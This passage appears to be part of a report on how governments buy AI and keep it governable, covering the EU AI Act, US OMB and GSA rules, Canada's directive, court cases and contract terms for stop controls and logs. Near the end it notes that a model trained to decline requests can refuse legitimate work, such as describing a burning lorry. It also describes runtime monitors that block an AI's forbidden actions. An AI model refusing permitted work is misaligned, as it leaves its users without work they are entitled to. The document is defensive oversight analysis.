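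This is most of what a buyer needs to define an operating envelope. The Act requires technical features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so an opaque model can comply. The instructions also describe the system only in general terms. An agency can learn from them that the score often misjudges people with irregular work, but a caseworker can't learn why it flagged a particular claimant.

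Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. According to the European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 14*, they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

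The Act gives a fuller account of governability than the American principle of 2020. It puts understanding and override in the same article, assigns both to people, and covers reversing outputs as well as stopping the system. But it requires these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no time limit or success rate. A supplier might claim to have dealt with automation bias by adding a warning to the screen. A buyer who wants more than that has to ask how many planted errors overseers caught when they used the tool.

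The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can relax this rule for police, border and asylum work. Compliance is easy to check, but two people who look at the same poor photograph may well make the same mistake.

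**Article 26** requires a public body, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The body must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

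The deployer must keep the logs that are under its control for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months may be too short for a benefits agency, because a claimant may need longer to learn of an error, appeal and reach a hearing. The agency should keep the logs for as long as anyone can challenge the decision. The requirement also leaves a gap if the tool runs on the supplier's servers, because the logs may then be outside the deployer's control.

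Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most listed high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and in what way, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. An agency cannot write a useful assessment without the supplier's error rates, so it should ask for them during the tender. If it starts the assessment after signing the contract, the findings are unlikely to change which system it chooses.

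Under a separate provision, Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a listed system has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Telling the person only that a score flagged them would hardly meet this requirement.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. That year an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. A four-year contract signed today will run well past December 2027, so a buyer should ask for compliance now, while bidders are still competing on price. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already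 applies and has its own rules on automated decisions.

### Three memoranda for federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Its civilian agencies work under memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that sets management rules for the executive branch. The memoranda bind agencies directly but suppliers only through contracts, and they do not cover national security systems.

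M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. During use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and intervention, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected must have timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

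Under the memorandum, agencies should test AI systems even when they have no access to the code, model or data. They can query the system and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results. Querying the system gives better evidence because the supplier cannot prepare for questions it hasn't seen.

The phrase "principal basis" creates the same difficulty as the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. An agency could say that its caseworkers' judgement is the principal basis for suspending payments, and that the fraud score only informs that judgement. To classify the tool honestly, the agency would need to measure how often caseworkers reject its flags.

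A companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, tells agencies to include the terms they need for those minimum practices in contracts for high-impact AI. It also tells them to protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Portability helps with override, because an agency that cannot leave a supplier will hesitate to switch off that supplier's tool.

M-26-04 followed in December 2025 and covers large language models. It carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the guidance also imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on contractors. At a minimum, an agency must obtain an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. User reports help with detection, but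 the memorandum is about model outputs and does little for a person who wants a decision reversed.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the US government. After drafts in March and June 2026, it issued the final version of its clause on large language models on 28 September. The clause has been in force since 19 October for new GSA solicitations and the contracts that result. It is a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's own procurement regulation. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule, with public comment. Law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Schedule contracts, the standing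 agreements from which agencies order.

The final text of the GSA clause, quoted in MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, requires the model to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability" for the use it has bought. It also calls for records of intermediate steps, but in a weaker form than the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed.

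| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and intervention | "A means" to implement them | "Commercially reasonable means" |
| Intermediate steps | A summary of actions and decision points, the choice of model with reasons, and retrieval methods with full sources | A summary of the steps that the system records |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor has dealt with performance problems | At any time |
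| Notice of a change that weakens safeguards or performance | Seven days | Seven days |
| Logs and metadata | Government data | Outside the definition of data outputs |

The clause requires a supplier to summarise only the intermediate steps that its system records, such as searches and opened files, so a supplier whose agent logs almost nothing has little to summarise. MeriTalk notes that the clause expressly does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. This omission matters little, because such explanations are often unfaithful and a plain record of what an agent did is more useful for governing it. The agency should specify in its order which steps the system must record.

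Suppliers must make the summary available through a documented programming interface and an audit trail, and on the user's screen if there is one. An agency can therefore write its own program to watch for odd behaviour. But it cannot rely on the clause for ownership of the logs, because the definition of data outputs has changed (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). If an agency may need the logs for an appeal in two years, it has to ask for them separately.

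The right to suspend use at any time is a clear improvement for the buyer, who no longer has to show a performance problem first. But officials need working controls to exercise this legal right, and a supplier could argue that a stop function built for one agency is not commercially reasonable. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency configures the model. The agency can use this requirement to demand a demonstration of the stop control as configured for its own staff.

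The clause applies only if a language model is a material feature of what the government buys and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It would not cover a fraud score built from tables of payments and addresses, because no language model is involved, though a wrong score may do more harm than a memo that a language model writes badly. The intervention tools are for the government, so a claimant benefits from them only if her agency uses them on her behalf.

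The company that signs the contract may not control the model either. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor who builds a product on another company's model remains responsible, yet may depend on that company to learn of changes and security incidents. A seven-day notice period is of little use if the contractor hears of a change a month late. Buyers should ask to see the notice terms in the contractor's agreement with the model's developer.

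### Canada's four levels

The EU and OMB rules draw one main line, between systems with a high impact and the rest. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, uses a scale. Before a department puts a system into production, it answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The result places the system at one of four levels, according to the effect of its decisions on people's rights, health and economic interests and how easily that effect can be undone. The 2019 version set these requirements for explanation and human involvement:

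| Level | Impact of the decisions | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | A general account of common results, for example on a website | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | On request, after a refusal | The system may decide alone |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | With every refusal | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |
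| IV | Very high, perpetual and irreversible | With every refusal | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |

The Treasury Board, which issues the directive, revised it in 2023 to specify what an explanation must contain, including the system's role and the main factors behind the decision. At every level, the department must also tell people how they can challenge a decision.

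Reversibility is a sensible basis for the scale because it measures how much a later override can achieve. A department that wrongly refuses a camping permit can issue it the next day. However, reversibility is easy to misjudge. Wrongly withholding a month's benefit looks reversible because the department can repay it with one transfer, but repayment will not undo an eviction caused by the missed payment. Departments also answer the questionnaire about their own systems, and they have an incentive to score them low because a low score saves them work.

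At the upper levels, the directive relies on a human to make the final decision, which leaves it open to Green's criticism of oversight policies. The duty to explain helps a little, because an official must look for the main factors behind a refusal in order to write them down.

The directive sets unusually explicit terms for purchased software. If a department uses a proprietary system, it must obtain and safely store every released version of the proprietary components. The government must also retain the right to access and test the system for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to let outside parties do so, with safeguards against disclosure so that the supplier can still keep its methods from competitors. These terms suit software that a department can store, but they work much less well for a language model that the supplier runs on its own servers and replaces every few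 months.

### Houston: a score that nobody could check

The Houston Independent School District rated its teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on students by comparing the students' test results with predicted ones. The district wanted to dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated the method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

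The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered whether the district's use of the scores violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away protected property. Many of the teachers had a protected property interest in their jobs. The court found that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and the district itself did not check the scores it received. The district also would not readily correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's data could alter everyone else's scores.

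The court let this claim go to trial and rejected the others. It accepted that the district could rationally use the scores even if they were a crude measure of teaching, so the ruling did not depend on their accuracy. It also declined to make SAS disclose its trade secrets. It reasoned that if a public agency bases such decisions on a secret algorithm and people cannot contest them fairly, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled before trial, later in 2017, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

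A settled case in a trial court does not bind other courts, but buyers should notice the risk its reasoning reveals. The district lost the use of what it had paid for, while the supplier kept its secret.

### SyRI: a secret risk model

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for finding possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It linked personal data from many public bodies and applied a risk model to pick out people worth investigating. Officials looked at the results before passing on a risk report, and no one lost a payment because of a report alone. The government refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would use them to avoid detection.

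In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate and important aim, but it could not tell whether the legislation struck a fair balance between that aim and the interference with private life. The state said the model was simple and did not learn by itself, but neither the court nor the people whose data it processed could verify this. The authorities also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had processed their data. They had used it in poorer neighbourhoods, which raised a risk of discrimination that outsiders could not examine. The law lacked sufficient safeguards, such as independent checks, to make up for the secrecy.

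The court ruled against SyRI even though there was a human check and a report was only a reason to investigate. An agency therefore cannot assume that a preliminary score will escape scrutiny. But the government's worry about evasion is fair, because a claimant who knows that two changes of address trigger an inquiry may hide the second. An agency could meet both concerns by giving an independent auditor the whole model, publishing its general factors and error rates, and keeping the exact thresholds confidential.

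### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a case involving a much smaller loss. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. Under the GDPR, people subject to such automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency gave her very little information, citing trade secrets.

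In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to contest the decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it has to show that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides what she may see.

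An agency can give the kind of explanation the court suggested even if its system is opaque. Suppose a claimant's fraud score is 71 and the agency investigates anyone above 65. The agency runs the same model again with one address in the past year instead of two, and the score drops to 62. It can now tell her that the second address made the difference, and she can reply that she had moved to care for her mother. Because the agency reran the model itself rather than a simplified imitation, the explanation is correct for that change, and nobody had to read the model's internal numbers. The result does not show that two addresses are a good reason to suspect anyone, which is for the review to decide.

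The GDPR's right to this information mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, but it can still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In 2023 the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A public body whose caseworkers nearly always follow the score should expect the same argument.

### What the supplier has to provide

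The agency answers to the claimant and the court, but the supplier holds much of what the agency needs to do so. Before using the fraud-scoring tool on real claims, the agency would have to obtain at least the following.

| What the agency has to do | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|
| Judge when to trust the score | Error rates for the agency's own kind of caseload, by group, with the conditions in which they no longer hold |
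| Check a disputed score | The inputs, output and model version for each decision, and a way to run that version again |
| Explain it to the claimant | The ability to change one fact, rerun the model and report the difference |
| Correct it | A way to repair one person's record and rescore her without waiting for a full recalculation |
| Find others with the same error | Logs that staff can search by version and input, kept for as long as people can appeal |
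| Stop the tool | A control that the agency's own staff can use, and a tested way to keep paying claimants without the score |
| Defend its use in court | Access for judges, regulators and independent experts, under confidentiality if necessary |

None of this requires the supplier to publish its source code. Source code alone would not have helped the Houston teachers much, since they needed to recalculate a particular score with the right data. Crowell & Moring reports that the June draft of GSA's clause excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights and trade secrets. A buyer could accept such a limit and still obtain everything in the table, as long as the trade-secret exception doesn't also cover error rates or the right to rerun the model.

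The ability to rerun an old version is the hardest of these to get from a supplier of language models, which may retire a model within a year or two. GSA's March draft called for reasonable efforts to give the agency access to a successor for 30 days before the old model was withdrawn, or 15 days for a minor version. This would let an agency compare the two, but would not help with an appeal heard after the old model was gone. Some language models also give different answers to the same question, so a rerun may not reproduce the disputed answer. If the supplier cannot keep the old version available, the agency should use the model only to find and organise documents, and have an official decide the claim and write down reasons based on the evidence in the file. An appeal body can then check those reasons without the model.

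## How is governability written into a contract?

A buyer writes governability into a contract by turning each principle into a requirement that a supplier can price, a tester can check and a court can enforce. Suppose the principle is that the people responsible for the imagery tool understand its limits. The ministry could carry it all the way to a remedy like this:

| Step | What the ministry writes |
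|---|---|
| Principle | The people responsible for the tool know its limits |
| Measurable requirement | In summer pictures of open desert, the tool misses fewer than 10% of vehicles |
| Evidence to be delivered | The supplier's test results by region and season, with the test pictures |
| Acceptance test | The ministry runs the tool on its own pictures of 500 vehicles, which the supplier has never seen |
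| Duty in service | Each month the supplier reports the miss rate on a sample that analysts have labelled by hand |
| Remedy | If the rate reaches 10%, the supplier repairs the tool at its own cost, and the monthly fee stops until the tool passes again |

If one step is missing, the others lose much of their value. Without an acceptance test, the 10% figure is an unverified promise. If the contract has no remedy, the ministry may still have to pay for a tool that fails the test.

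The pass mark needs as much care as the requirement. If the ministry accepts any tool that misses fewer than 50 of the 500 vehicles, a tool with a true miss rate of 10% will pass nearly half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, the ministry should accept no more than 38 misses. The supplier can fairly object that a tool with a true rate of 8%, which meets the requirement, would then fail about three times in five. With 2,000 vehicles and a limit of 177 misses, the ministry keeps its 95% confidence and the same tool fails only about 8% of the time. The contract should specify who pays for labelling the extra pictures.

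### What each phase closes off

Goussac and Boulanin say the military's task at the specification stage is to write "explicit, testable and contractable" requirements before it asks for tenders. Principles of responsible AI left out at that point may be difficult to "retrofit". The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which risks and failures. For the imagery tool, each of their six phases rules out a different option.

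| Phase | What the ministry settles | What is hard to fix afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operational requirements | Whether it needs an opaque model at all | The choice of technology, once the budget names an AI tool |
| Technical requirements | Who can stop the tool, how fast, and what the logs record | A design in which the stop control depends on the model |
| Tenders | The terms on which every bidder prices its offer | Missing terms, because a new requirement may mean reopening the competition |
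| Evaluation and selection | Which supplier's claims survive the ministry's own tests | The ministry's bargaining power, since the other bidders have gone home |
| Contract and delivery | The acceptance test, and rights to test, suspend and leave | Missing rights after signature, and the power to withhold payment after acceptance |
| Review | What the next contract should change | Evidence that nobody collected while the tool was in use |

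Faster ways of buying can remove a procurement phase. Ukrainian military units buy directly from Brave1, a state-run online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. A unit that picks a drone from a catalogue writes no specification, so the officials who admit products to the catalogue have to set the requirements for stopping and testing them on behalf of every buyer. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review before they are listed, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how the review works.

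Under the British model of 2024, project teams deliver a "minimum deployable capability" quickly and improve it later. If a team leaves the override out of that minimum, people will use the first version without one, and the override will have to compete with new features for money in every later round. The first version should include the override because the ministry knows least about that version.

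Goussac and Boulanin also recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. A company that knows a year ahead that its system must be able to stop within ten seconds can design for that cheaply. They see a risk that the closer collaboration many militaries now want with industry will let suppliers shape the requirements. For example, if a company's tool can stop only between batches of pictures, its engineers will probably tell the ministry that this is the industry norm. Before talking to the company, the ministry should work out how fast it needs to be able to stop the tool.

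### Negative requirements

Most requirements state what a system must do. *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026), a US Naval Postgraduate School project, argues that buyers of AI also need negative requirements, which state "what the system must not do under any conditions". The project found that military programmes often imply such limits in safety analyses but rarely manage them as formal requirements with an owner, a version history and a test.

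Negative requirements suit opaque systems because the buyer can write and check them without knowing how the system works internally. The ministry can list actions that would be unacceptable however a neural network arrived at them, even though nobody can specify the steps by which the network should recognise a lorry or list every correct output in advance. Fasano and Silva were thinking of uncrewed submarines, which at depth have no satellite link and only slow, unreliable acoustic ones. An operator often can't intervene, so the vehicle needs built-in limits.

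They derive each limit from a hazard, which an analysis of safety, the mission, the law or ethics has identified. The link to a hazard keeps the list honest. If nobody can name the harm that a limit prevents, the limit is probably just an obstacle to useful work. For the imagery tool, the list might start like this:

| Hazard | Negative requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A commander acts on a flag that no analyst has seen | The tool must not send a flag outside the queue without an analyst's approval | The queue software blocks the message, and testers try to get round the block |
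| Analysts trust results from conditions that nobody has tested | The tool must not show a confidence score on a picture with more than 10% snow cover | A program compares snow data with what the screen displays |
| Analysts take an ambulance for a military lorry | In the tested conditions, the tool must not label more than 1% of marked ambulances as military | Testers measure the rate on labelled pictures |

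A runtime monitor can enforce the limits on sending flags and showing scores, but not the limit on mislabelling ambulances. If the ministry wrote that the tool must never mislabel an ambulance, no supplier could meet the requirement and no tester could confirm that it had been met. A supplier that signed anyway would presumably be counting on the ministry not to enforce it. The words "under any conditions" belong only in limits that something other than the model can enforce. Other limits need a maximum error rate and a list of the conditions under which it applies.

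To enforce the limits, Fasano and Silva propose a "sidecar", a runtime monitor that blocks any decision that breaks one. Their more original suggestion is that the buyer can order the sidecar under its own line in the contract or from a different company, so that the firm it pays for performance does not also decide how strictly to enforce the limits. Each new version of the AI must then pass tests against the same limits, which only the buyer can change.

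When the work is split between two companies and the vehicle enters a forbidden area, the AI company can blame the sidecar and the sidecar company can blame the data it received. The contract should make one party responsible for testing the two together, and in many cases that will have to be the buyer. Fasano and Silva worked the idea through for an imaginary submarine programme but did not build anything, so the evidence that such a monitor works has to come from projects like the F-16's collision-avoidance system.

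No list of hazards is complete. The ministry will discover new ones once the system is in service, so it should agree with the supplier in advance on a price and timetable for adding a limit. Otherwise the supplier can treat each addition as a new project.

### What the drafting tools provide

In 2022 the US Department of Defense (DoD) planned standard contract clauses for AI as part of its responsible AI strategy, known as the pathway. The clauses were to cover independent government testing, training and documentation, performance monitoring, and rights to data. According to Breaking Defense, they were also to provide "methods of immediate remediation" when the DoD could not use a supplier's AI in line with its own ethical principles. The plan covered the right subjects, but it did not set a deadline for "immediate" remediation or specify who pays for the repair and what happens if it fails.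 It is unclear whether the DoD ever issued the finished clauses.

DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued an AI ethics toolkit in November 2023. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023) describes it as an online platform with modules of guidance and assessments for project teams. Staff working through DoD's *Pathway to AI Readiness* must still answer whether they are using the toolkit effectively.

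The toolkit draws on guidelines and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military. The worksheets contain questions for planning, development and deployment, such as who is responsible for the system and how the team would roll it back. Asking these questions early gives the team time to fill any gaps it finds. But the answers on a worksheet do not bind the supplier, so the buyer has to write commitments such as "the ministry can return to the previous version within an hour" into the contract.

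IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers how public buyers procure AI and automated decision systems, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. An agency that has never bought AI can use the standard to decide who should do what, but must choose the error rates and time limits itself.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are closer to a finished text, though they are not binding. They follow the AI Act, so the Commission wrote them for civilian buyers, but a defence ministry could still borrow from them.

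| Subject | What the EU clauses provide | What the buyer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe state | Who can use it, how fast it works and how often it may fail |
| Testing | Tests before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in the buyer's own environment if it asks | The metrics and the thresholds |
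| Logs | Automatic logs, which the supplier hands over at the end of the contract if it controls them | The fields, and real-time access, which is optional |
| Changes | A new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" | Notice before the change, and tests after smaller ones |
| Faults | A duty to "immediately take the necessary corrective actions" | A deadline, and a reduction in price |
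| Audit | One audit a year, or an audit in relation to a substantial modification | What the auditor will test |

Under these clauses the supplier assesses whether its own system conforms and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. "Delivery" happens when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions. A cautious buyer would want to make these judgements itself. The clauses contain no acceptance test because the Commission designed them as a schedule to a larger contract that would cover acceptance, payment and liability. A buyer who attaches them to an ordinary software contract may have no contractual test of the stop button.

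In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity an "empty shell". The article refers to an annex for the required levels of accuracy, but the annex contains only an instruction to describe them. The annexes on transparency and human oversight are blank in the same way. He expects buyers with little expertise either to refer to whatever standards exist or to let bidders propose the content, which makes the buyer a "rule-taker". The clauses also have a light version for AI that is not high-risk, whose 2023 edition had no default terms on corrective action or audit.

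Sanchez-Graells is right about the annexes, which hold nearly all of the measurable content. His criticism is less persuasive about the clauses as a whole, because the terms on audits, logs and handover give the buyer procedural rights that it can use as written. He suggests a library of developed options for each annex. This would help small agencies most. Ten benefits agencies that buy similar scoring tools could share one tested annex on overrides, and each could adjust the figures to its own caseload. He would also have an independent authority approve AI purchases, because he thinks contracts alone cannot replace regulation.

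### Terms that opacity makes necessary

When a buyer can't inspect how a system reaches its outputs, it needs contract rights to other information about the system. Suppliers have reasonable objections to most of these rights, and a buyer who ignores those objections will face higher prices or lose bidders.

The most important right is access for independent testing, both during the competition and throughout the contract. Goussac and Boulanin write that states "cannot simply accept supplier assurances" and need either their own technical staff or trusted outside evaluators. In November 2025, Britain's Defence AI Centre began piloting the AI Model Arena, a shared platform that evaluates models against the ministry's benchmarks. Suppliers worry that unlimited testing would let a customer or a rival copy the model from its answers, and that testing takes up their engineers' time. A workable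 compromise is to test through the normal interface, with a cap on queries and a ban on using the answers to train another model. Under a sensible European Commission rule, the buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee to the supplier, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. A dispute over the fee does not let the supplier suspend its work.

**Logs** let the ministry reconstruct what happened even when nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. The supplier may object to the cost of storage and to releasing reasoning text that competitors could learn from. Most investigations can begin with a basic record of each event: the input's reference number, the output, the model version, the time, the user and any command. The supplier can send these records to the ministry's own storage as events occur. If an investigation needs the reasoning text, the supplier can show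 it to an outside evaluator in confidence.

Updates are harder to cover. The EU clauses require a new assessment only after a change that affects compliance or the system's purpose, but with an opaque model nobody can judge a change's effect before testing it. A better trigger is any change to the model's parameters, its standing instructions or its monitor, however small the supplier thinks it is. The supplier will object that it can't leave a security hole open for 30 days while a customer runs tests. The contract can therefore let it install security repairs at once if it notifies the ministry within 24 hours and the ministry retests afterwards. For other updates, the ministry needs notice, early access to the new version and the right to stay on the old one until the new one passes. Seven days, the period in the General Services Administration's clause, is probably too short to label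 a fresh set of pictures. The supplier will also object that it runs one version for all its customers. Keeping an old version running costs money, so the ministry should ask bidders to price a fixed period, such as six months.

The ministry also needs prompt notice of incidents at other customers that use the same version of the tool. The EU clauses require the supplier to have procedures for reporting serious incidents but set no deadline for telling the buyer. Suppliers fear that a report will count as an admission of fault or expose another customer's secrets. The contract can require a first notice within 24 hours, which omits the customer's name and does not count as an admission of fault, and a fuller account within 30 days. It should define an incident by its effect, such as a failed stop or a breach of a negative requirement. If the definition depended on the cause, the supplier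 could delay notice until it had found the cause.

Asking for documentation raises the problem of trade secrets. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), a paper on data licensing from George Mason University, notes that handing over source code, proprietary datasets or software architecture is "far outside of the norm" for commercial AI firms. It recommends that defence buyers assess what they need and write custom licences. In practice, the ministry can start with the question it has to answer and ask for the least revealing document that answers it. To learn whether the supplier trained the tool on pictures of snow, the ministry needs a table of pictures by region and season, not the pictures themselves. If it needs the source code only in case the supplier goes bankrupt, a neutral third party can hold the code until then. An optional article in the EU clauses asks for much more, including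 source code, datasets and the choice of parameters. A buyer who copies it without thinking may lose good bidders over documents its staff would never read.

A supplier that builds on another company's base model can't promise notice of changes it isn't told about. The EU clauses require the supplier to document any third-party pre-trained systems, how it has used them and under what licence. The ministry should add terms that keep the supplier responsible for the whole product and require it to run a fixed set of test inputs every day and report any unexplained change in the answers. These tests detect an unannounced update within about a day without help from the base model's developer. If the developer withdraws the model, the supplier can offer a replacement, but the ministry should be free to test it and to end the contract without penalty if it fails.

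The contract also needs exit terms, because dependence on one supplier weakens an override. The supplier will not want to give away the model, and usually it doesn't have to. The ministry mainly needs its own pictures and labels, the logs, the test set and the list of known faults. The EU clauses let the buyer choose a common file format for returning datasets. They also include an optional term requiring the supplier to hand over what the buyer needs to manage the risks itself if it keeps using the system after the contract ends. It is worth paying to run the old and new tools side by side, perhaps for 90 days, so that analysts can compare them on the same pictures.

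### A worked example

Suppose the ministry's draft contract contains the sentence "The operator can disengage the system." To make it enforceable, the ministry must first find out how much time the operator has before a wrong flag can do harm outside the room. It times its analysts and finds that none of them passes a flag to another unit within 120 seconds of its entering the queue, so the operator has two minutes.

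The ministry divides that time between the parties. The supplier's monitor has 30 seconds to raise an alert, the duty supervisor has 60 seconds to decide, and the supplier's stop control has 10 seconds to work. This adds up to 100 seconds and leaves 20 to spare. If the contract gave the supplier a single limit of 100 seconds, the supplier would have to answer for a supervisor who had gone to make tea, and it would either refuse the term or charge for the risk. The figures are illustrative, but the finished requirement might look like this:

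| Element | Term |
|---|---|
| Person | The duty supervisor can stop the tool from her own screen without the supplier's help |
| Result | No new flag from the tool enters any queue, and the software marks all its flags from the past hour as withdrawn |
| Time limits | An alert appears within 30 seconds of the first picture with more than 10% snow cover, and a stop takes full effect within 10 seconds of the command |
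| Failure rate | Below 1% in each test condition, with 95% confidence |
| Test conditions | Normal load, double load, a frozen tool, no connection to the supplier's servers, and a backup terminal |
| Trials | 299 in each condition without a failure, or 1,495 in total |
| Trials with staff | 30 supervisors each face one unannounced trial in a normal shift and give the command within 60 seconds |
| Log fields | Cause and time of the alert, user, time of the command, time of the last flag, model and software versions, withdrawn flags, and units notified |
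| Update trigger | A change to the monitor, queue software or stop control requires all 1,495 trials, and a new model version requires 299 at normal load |
| Remedy at acceptance | The ministry withholds 30% of the price until the tool passes, and may cancel and recover its money after two failed attempts |
| Remedy in service | After a failed stop the fee ends at once, and the ministry may leave without penalty if the supplier has not repaired and retested the control in ten working days |

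The ministry should insist on 299 trials in each of the five conditions, the number given by the usual calculation for a failure rate below 1%. If about 300 trials were spread over all five, only 60 would involve a frozen tool, which is when the supervisor most needs the switch. Sixty trials without a failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%. A script can run the trials, and at five minutes each, all 1,495 take just over five days. The testers should vary the load, the timing and the pictures between trials, since repeating the same trial would mostly confirm the same result.

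The trials with staff give weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. Thirty successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. If a supervisor is too slow, the parties also have to find out why. The ministry is responsible for poor training, but the supplier should redesign the alert if it appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the screen. The queue software, not the tool, should write the log.

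The original sentence was loose enough that a supplier could claim the operator can disengage the system even if the button took effect only at the end of the current batch, 40 minutes later. The supplier could also argue that "the operator" is its own engineer, whom the ministry can telephone during office hours. Or the button could clear the boxes from the supervisor's screen while the tool kept sending flags to everyone else.

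The longer version rules these out, but a useless tool could still pass it. A tool that never flags anything will pass all 1,495 trials, because no new flag will enter the queue within ten seconds of the command. A monitor that raises an alert on every picture will also meet the 30-second limit. The ministry therefore has to pair the stop requirement with requirements for useful performance. The same version of the tool, at the same settings, must pass the accuracy test on 2,000 vehicles, with a cap on false flags. Its monitor must raise no more than two false alerts in a 30-day trial run. Each stop trial in which the tool is meant to be working should also begin with the tool flagging vehicles that the testers know are there, to show that it was producing flags before the command.

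## Who should be able to restrict, change or switch off a purchased system?

A buyer should always be able to stop a purchased AI system without the supplier's help. It is harder to decide whether the supplier should also be able to stop the system, change it or forbid some uses. In 2026 a disagreement about forbidden uses ended the US Department of Defense's contracts with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and led to lawsuits in two courts.

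### Four powers over a purchased model

Suppose the ministry adds a language model to its imagery tool to write a short report on each flagged vehicle. "Control" of that model can refer to four powers.

The supplier can forbid a use by contract, for example by barring the ministry from using the reports to choose targets. But the software does not prevent an officer from doing so, and the supplier can respond only if it finds out.

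The supplier can also train the model to decline certain requests. These refusals are part of the model's internal numbers, so they remain wherever the model is installed, and a new contract does not remove them. The training can also make the model refuse legitimate requests. For example, a model trained to avoid violent content might decline to describe a burning lorry.

If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can replace it with another version or withdraw it. Anyone with access to the running system may also be able to stop it mid-task.

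Who holds these powers depends mainly on where the model runs. With hosted access, the buyer sends requests to the supplier's servers. In an isolated installation, the buyer runs its own copy with no connection to the supplier. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download.

| Power | Hosted access | Isolated government installation | Open weights |
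|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid uses by contract | Supplier, which may be able to see a breach | Supplier, which cannot see a breach | Developer, through a licence that it can rarely enforce |
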